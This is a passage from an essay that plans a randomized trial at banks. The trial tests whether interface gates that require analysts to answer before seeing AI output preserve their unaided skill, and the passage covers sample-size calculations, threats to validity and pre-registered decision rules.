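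1. **Start with people who work independently.** With n people in each arm, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is √(2/n) standard deviations. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get there 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. Setting 0.3 = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.3² = 174.2, which rounds up to 175 people per arm.
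2. **Use the baseline test.** If baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the baseline accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in final scores. The remaining 51% is what the trial has to see through, so it needs 175 × 0.51, or about 89 people.
3. **Allow for teams.** Colleagues share managers and habits, so ten of them provide less information than ten strangers. An intraclass correlation of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation lies between teams. With teams of ten, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 129.
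4. **Allow for drop-out.** If 20% leave before the final test, the banks have to recruit 129 / 0.8, or about 162 people per arm. They can only assign whole teams, so this means 17 teams.

All six arms would need 102 teams and 1,020 analysts. If the banks can't recruit that many, the three most useful arms are free use, commit-first, and approval with extra time, which together need 51 teams.

The test is two-sided because a gate might reduce learning. In an experiment by Bednar and colleagues that La Gaceta describes, law students who used AI for a first summary of the law later did better than the control group when both groups worked without it. They might have learned less under a rule that barred them from using AI at the start. *Designing Against Deskilling* used a one-sided test to plan for the same difference of 0.3, which lowered the required sample from 175 to 139 people per arm,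 before any adjustment for baseline scores or teams.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the example | People per arm | Teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 17 |
| 32% drop out, as in the patent-lawyer trial | 190 | 19 |
| Three gates compared with free use, with a stricter test for each | 216 | 22 |
| True difference of 0.2 | 364 | 37 |
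| True difference of 0.1 | 1,456 | 146 |

For observational research on students, Fan recommends planning for differences of 0.1 to 0.2 and expects this to take thousands of participants. Fan also advises researchers to simulate the whole study beforehand, because a formula works poorly when teams are unequal, drop-out is uneven and software changes. Even without those complications, 17 teams are few enough to justify adding one or two to each arm.

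### What could spoil the result

The most common problem will probably be analysts who pass the gate without thinking. If half of the commit-first group enters placeholders and gains nothing, an effect of 0.3 shrinks to 0.15, and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it. The researchers should still analyse everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, because excluding the careless half would leave only the more conscientious analysts in that group. They should then use the logs to count the first answers that match neither the accounts nor any reasonable calculation. Fan adds that a measure of thinking has to vary within an arm. A measure that gives every commit-first analyst the same high score only records which interface they have.

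Repetition makes this worse. de Jong compares reflective prompts to computer warnings, which people learn to dismiss when they see them too often. An earlier experiment by de Jong and colleagues (2025) found that people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to solve the problem themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. Measuring careful use every month would show whether it fades over the year or was missing from the start in the hardest cases.

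Analysts may also use AI outside the rules, for instance on their own phones. The commit-first, unaided and no-AI groups would then resemble the free-use group, and the trial would underestimate the benefit of practice. Supervision prevents unauthorized use during the tests, but not during the year of work before them. An anonymous survey in every group could estimate how many analysts do this, if they trust it to be anonymous.

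Trust is a wider problem because the trial records each analyst's errors, speed and confidence. If managers can see these results, analysts have reason to hide mistakes or refuse to take part. Fan proposes that a separate research group hold the data, that nobody use them for decisions about individuals, and that people be able to opt out without penalty. Fan wrote these rules for students, but employees need them at least as much.

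Staff turnover can bias the trial as well as shrink it, because a gate may change who stays. The banks should offer to pay leavers to take the final test. They should also report how many people left each arm, and how much the result would change if all the analysts who missed the test had scored badly.

The AI will change during the year. The researchers could freeze one version, but by the end they would be testing a system that no bank still uses. Updating every arm on the same day keeps the comparison fair, although the result then averages over several models. To see whether the gate's effect depends on the model, the researchers can give all analysts a fixed set of old drafts at each stage and compare how well they catch errors in the old drafts and in new ones.

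De Jong suggests that withholding the AI's answer could help novices develop their own reasoning but would be tedious for experts, who can already evaluate the answer. The banks should therefore balance novices and experts across the trial arms. But a trial that can detect an overall effect of 0.3 cannot reliably detect a difference of 0.3 between the effects on novices and on experts. Detecting that difference takes four times as many people, half of them novices and half experts, before any allowance for teams. The researchers should also report the spread of scores, because an average can hide gains and losses, as it did among the junior patent lawyers.

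A final risk is that the trial gives staff time that banks would later take away. De Jong asks how such designs can survive in workplaces that reward speed. If the banks relax productivity targets during the trial, the results will only show how a gate works under relaxed targets. The banks should keep their normal targets, adjusted only for the extra minutes that each arm's rules allow.

### Deciding what each result would justify

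The researchers should publish their thresholds before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose a definition of success to suit the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether they want to show that one option is better than another, no worse than it or equivalent to it. It also recommends naming possible harms in advance, including skill atrophy and over-reliance, and reporting them for every group even when the differences are not significant.

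The banks could judge unaided skill at month 12 by the 95% interval around the difference between a gate and free use. Skill counts as up if the whole interval is above zero, and as unchanged if the interval includes zero and stays between −0.3 and 0.3, where any effect would be too small to matter to them. With the planned sample, the interval extends about 0.21 on either side of the estimate. An estimate above 0.21 counts as up, one within 0.09 of zero counts as unchanged, and one between 0.09 and 0.21 is inconclusive.

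A nonsignificant result is therefore not enough to show that skill is unchanged. If a gate had no effect, this trial would have only about a 60% chance of showing that.

Aided performance is the number of memos per hour that pass the blind review. Suppose the banks will accept a loss of up to 5%. The commit-first gate adds ten minutes to a four-hour memo, which lowers performance by about 4%, so it might stay within the limit. A lender that handles small applications in a few minutes each would have to set a much higher limit or apply the gate to only some cases. The change in performance counts as a gain if its whole interval is above zero, as within the limit if the interval excludes losses greater than 5%, and as beyond the limit if the interval contains only losses greater than 5%.

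| Unaided skill | Aided performance | What the result would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Introduce the gate for similar work and repeat the trial elsewhere |
| Up | Level, or down within the limit | Introduce it where undetected errors or outages are expensive |
| Up | Down beyond the limit | Use it in training or on a small share of cases, and test that version |
| Unchanged | Up | Keep it for better work, and maintain skill by other means |
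| Unchanged | Level or down | Remove it, unless the law requires it or it catches enough costly errors |
| Down | Any | Stop using it for people who need to work without AI |
| Unresolved | Any | Extend the trial, and make no claim about skill |

The results from the extra-time arm can change the decision in the first three rows. If analysts in that arm gained as much skill as the commit-first group, the banks should pay for the extra time and don't need to require a first answer. The planted errors matter most when skill is unchanged and performance falls. If the gate stops one additional bad loan of €500,000 a year and the lost output costs €200,000, the bank has a good reason to keep the gate even though nobody learns from it.

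De Jong asks how much evidence should be enough to adopt a reflective design, and how much to reject one. The answer can reasonably depend on how burdensome the design is. A bank could try a commit-first gate on one memo in ten without waiting for a large trial, because the gate adds only about 0.4% to total working time and is easy to remove. The bank would need a result from the first two rows of the table before requiring the gate on every memo or telling regulators that it maintains staff competence.

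Even a clear gain in skill may not keep a gate in use. De Jong points out that if a rival tool offers the same help without the delay, companies will feel pressure to switch to it. A bank whose gate raises skill but lowers output, even within the limit, would be at a disadvantage to banks without a gate. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every lender to use the gate, but it would first need results from more than one group of banks and more than one version of the AI.
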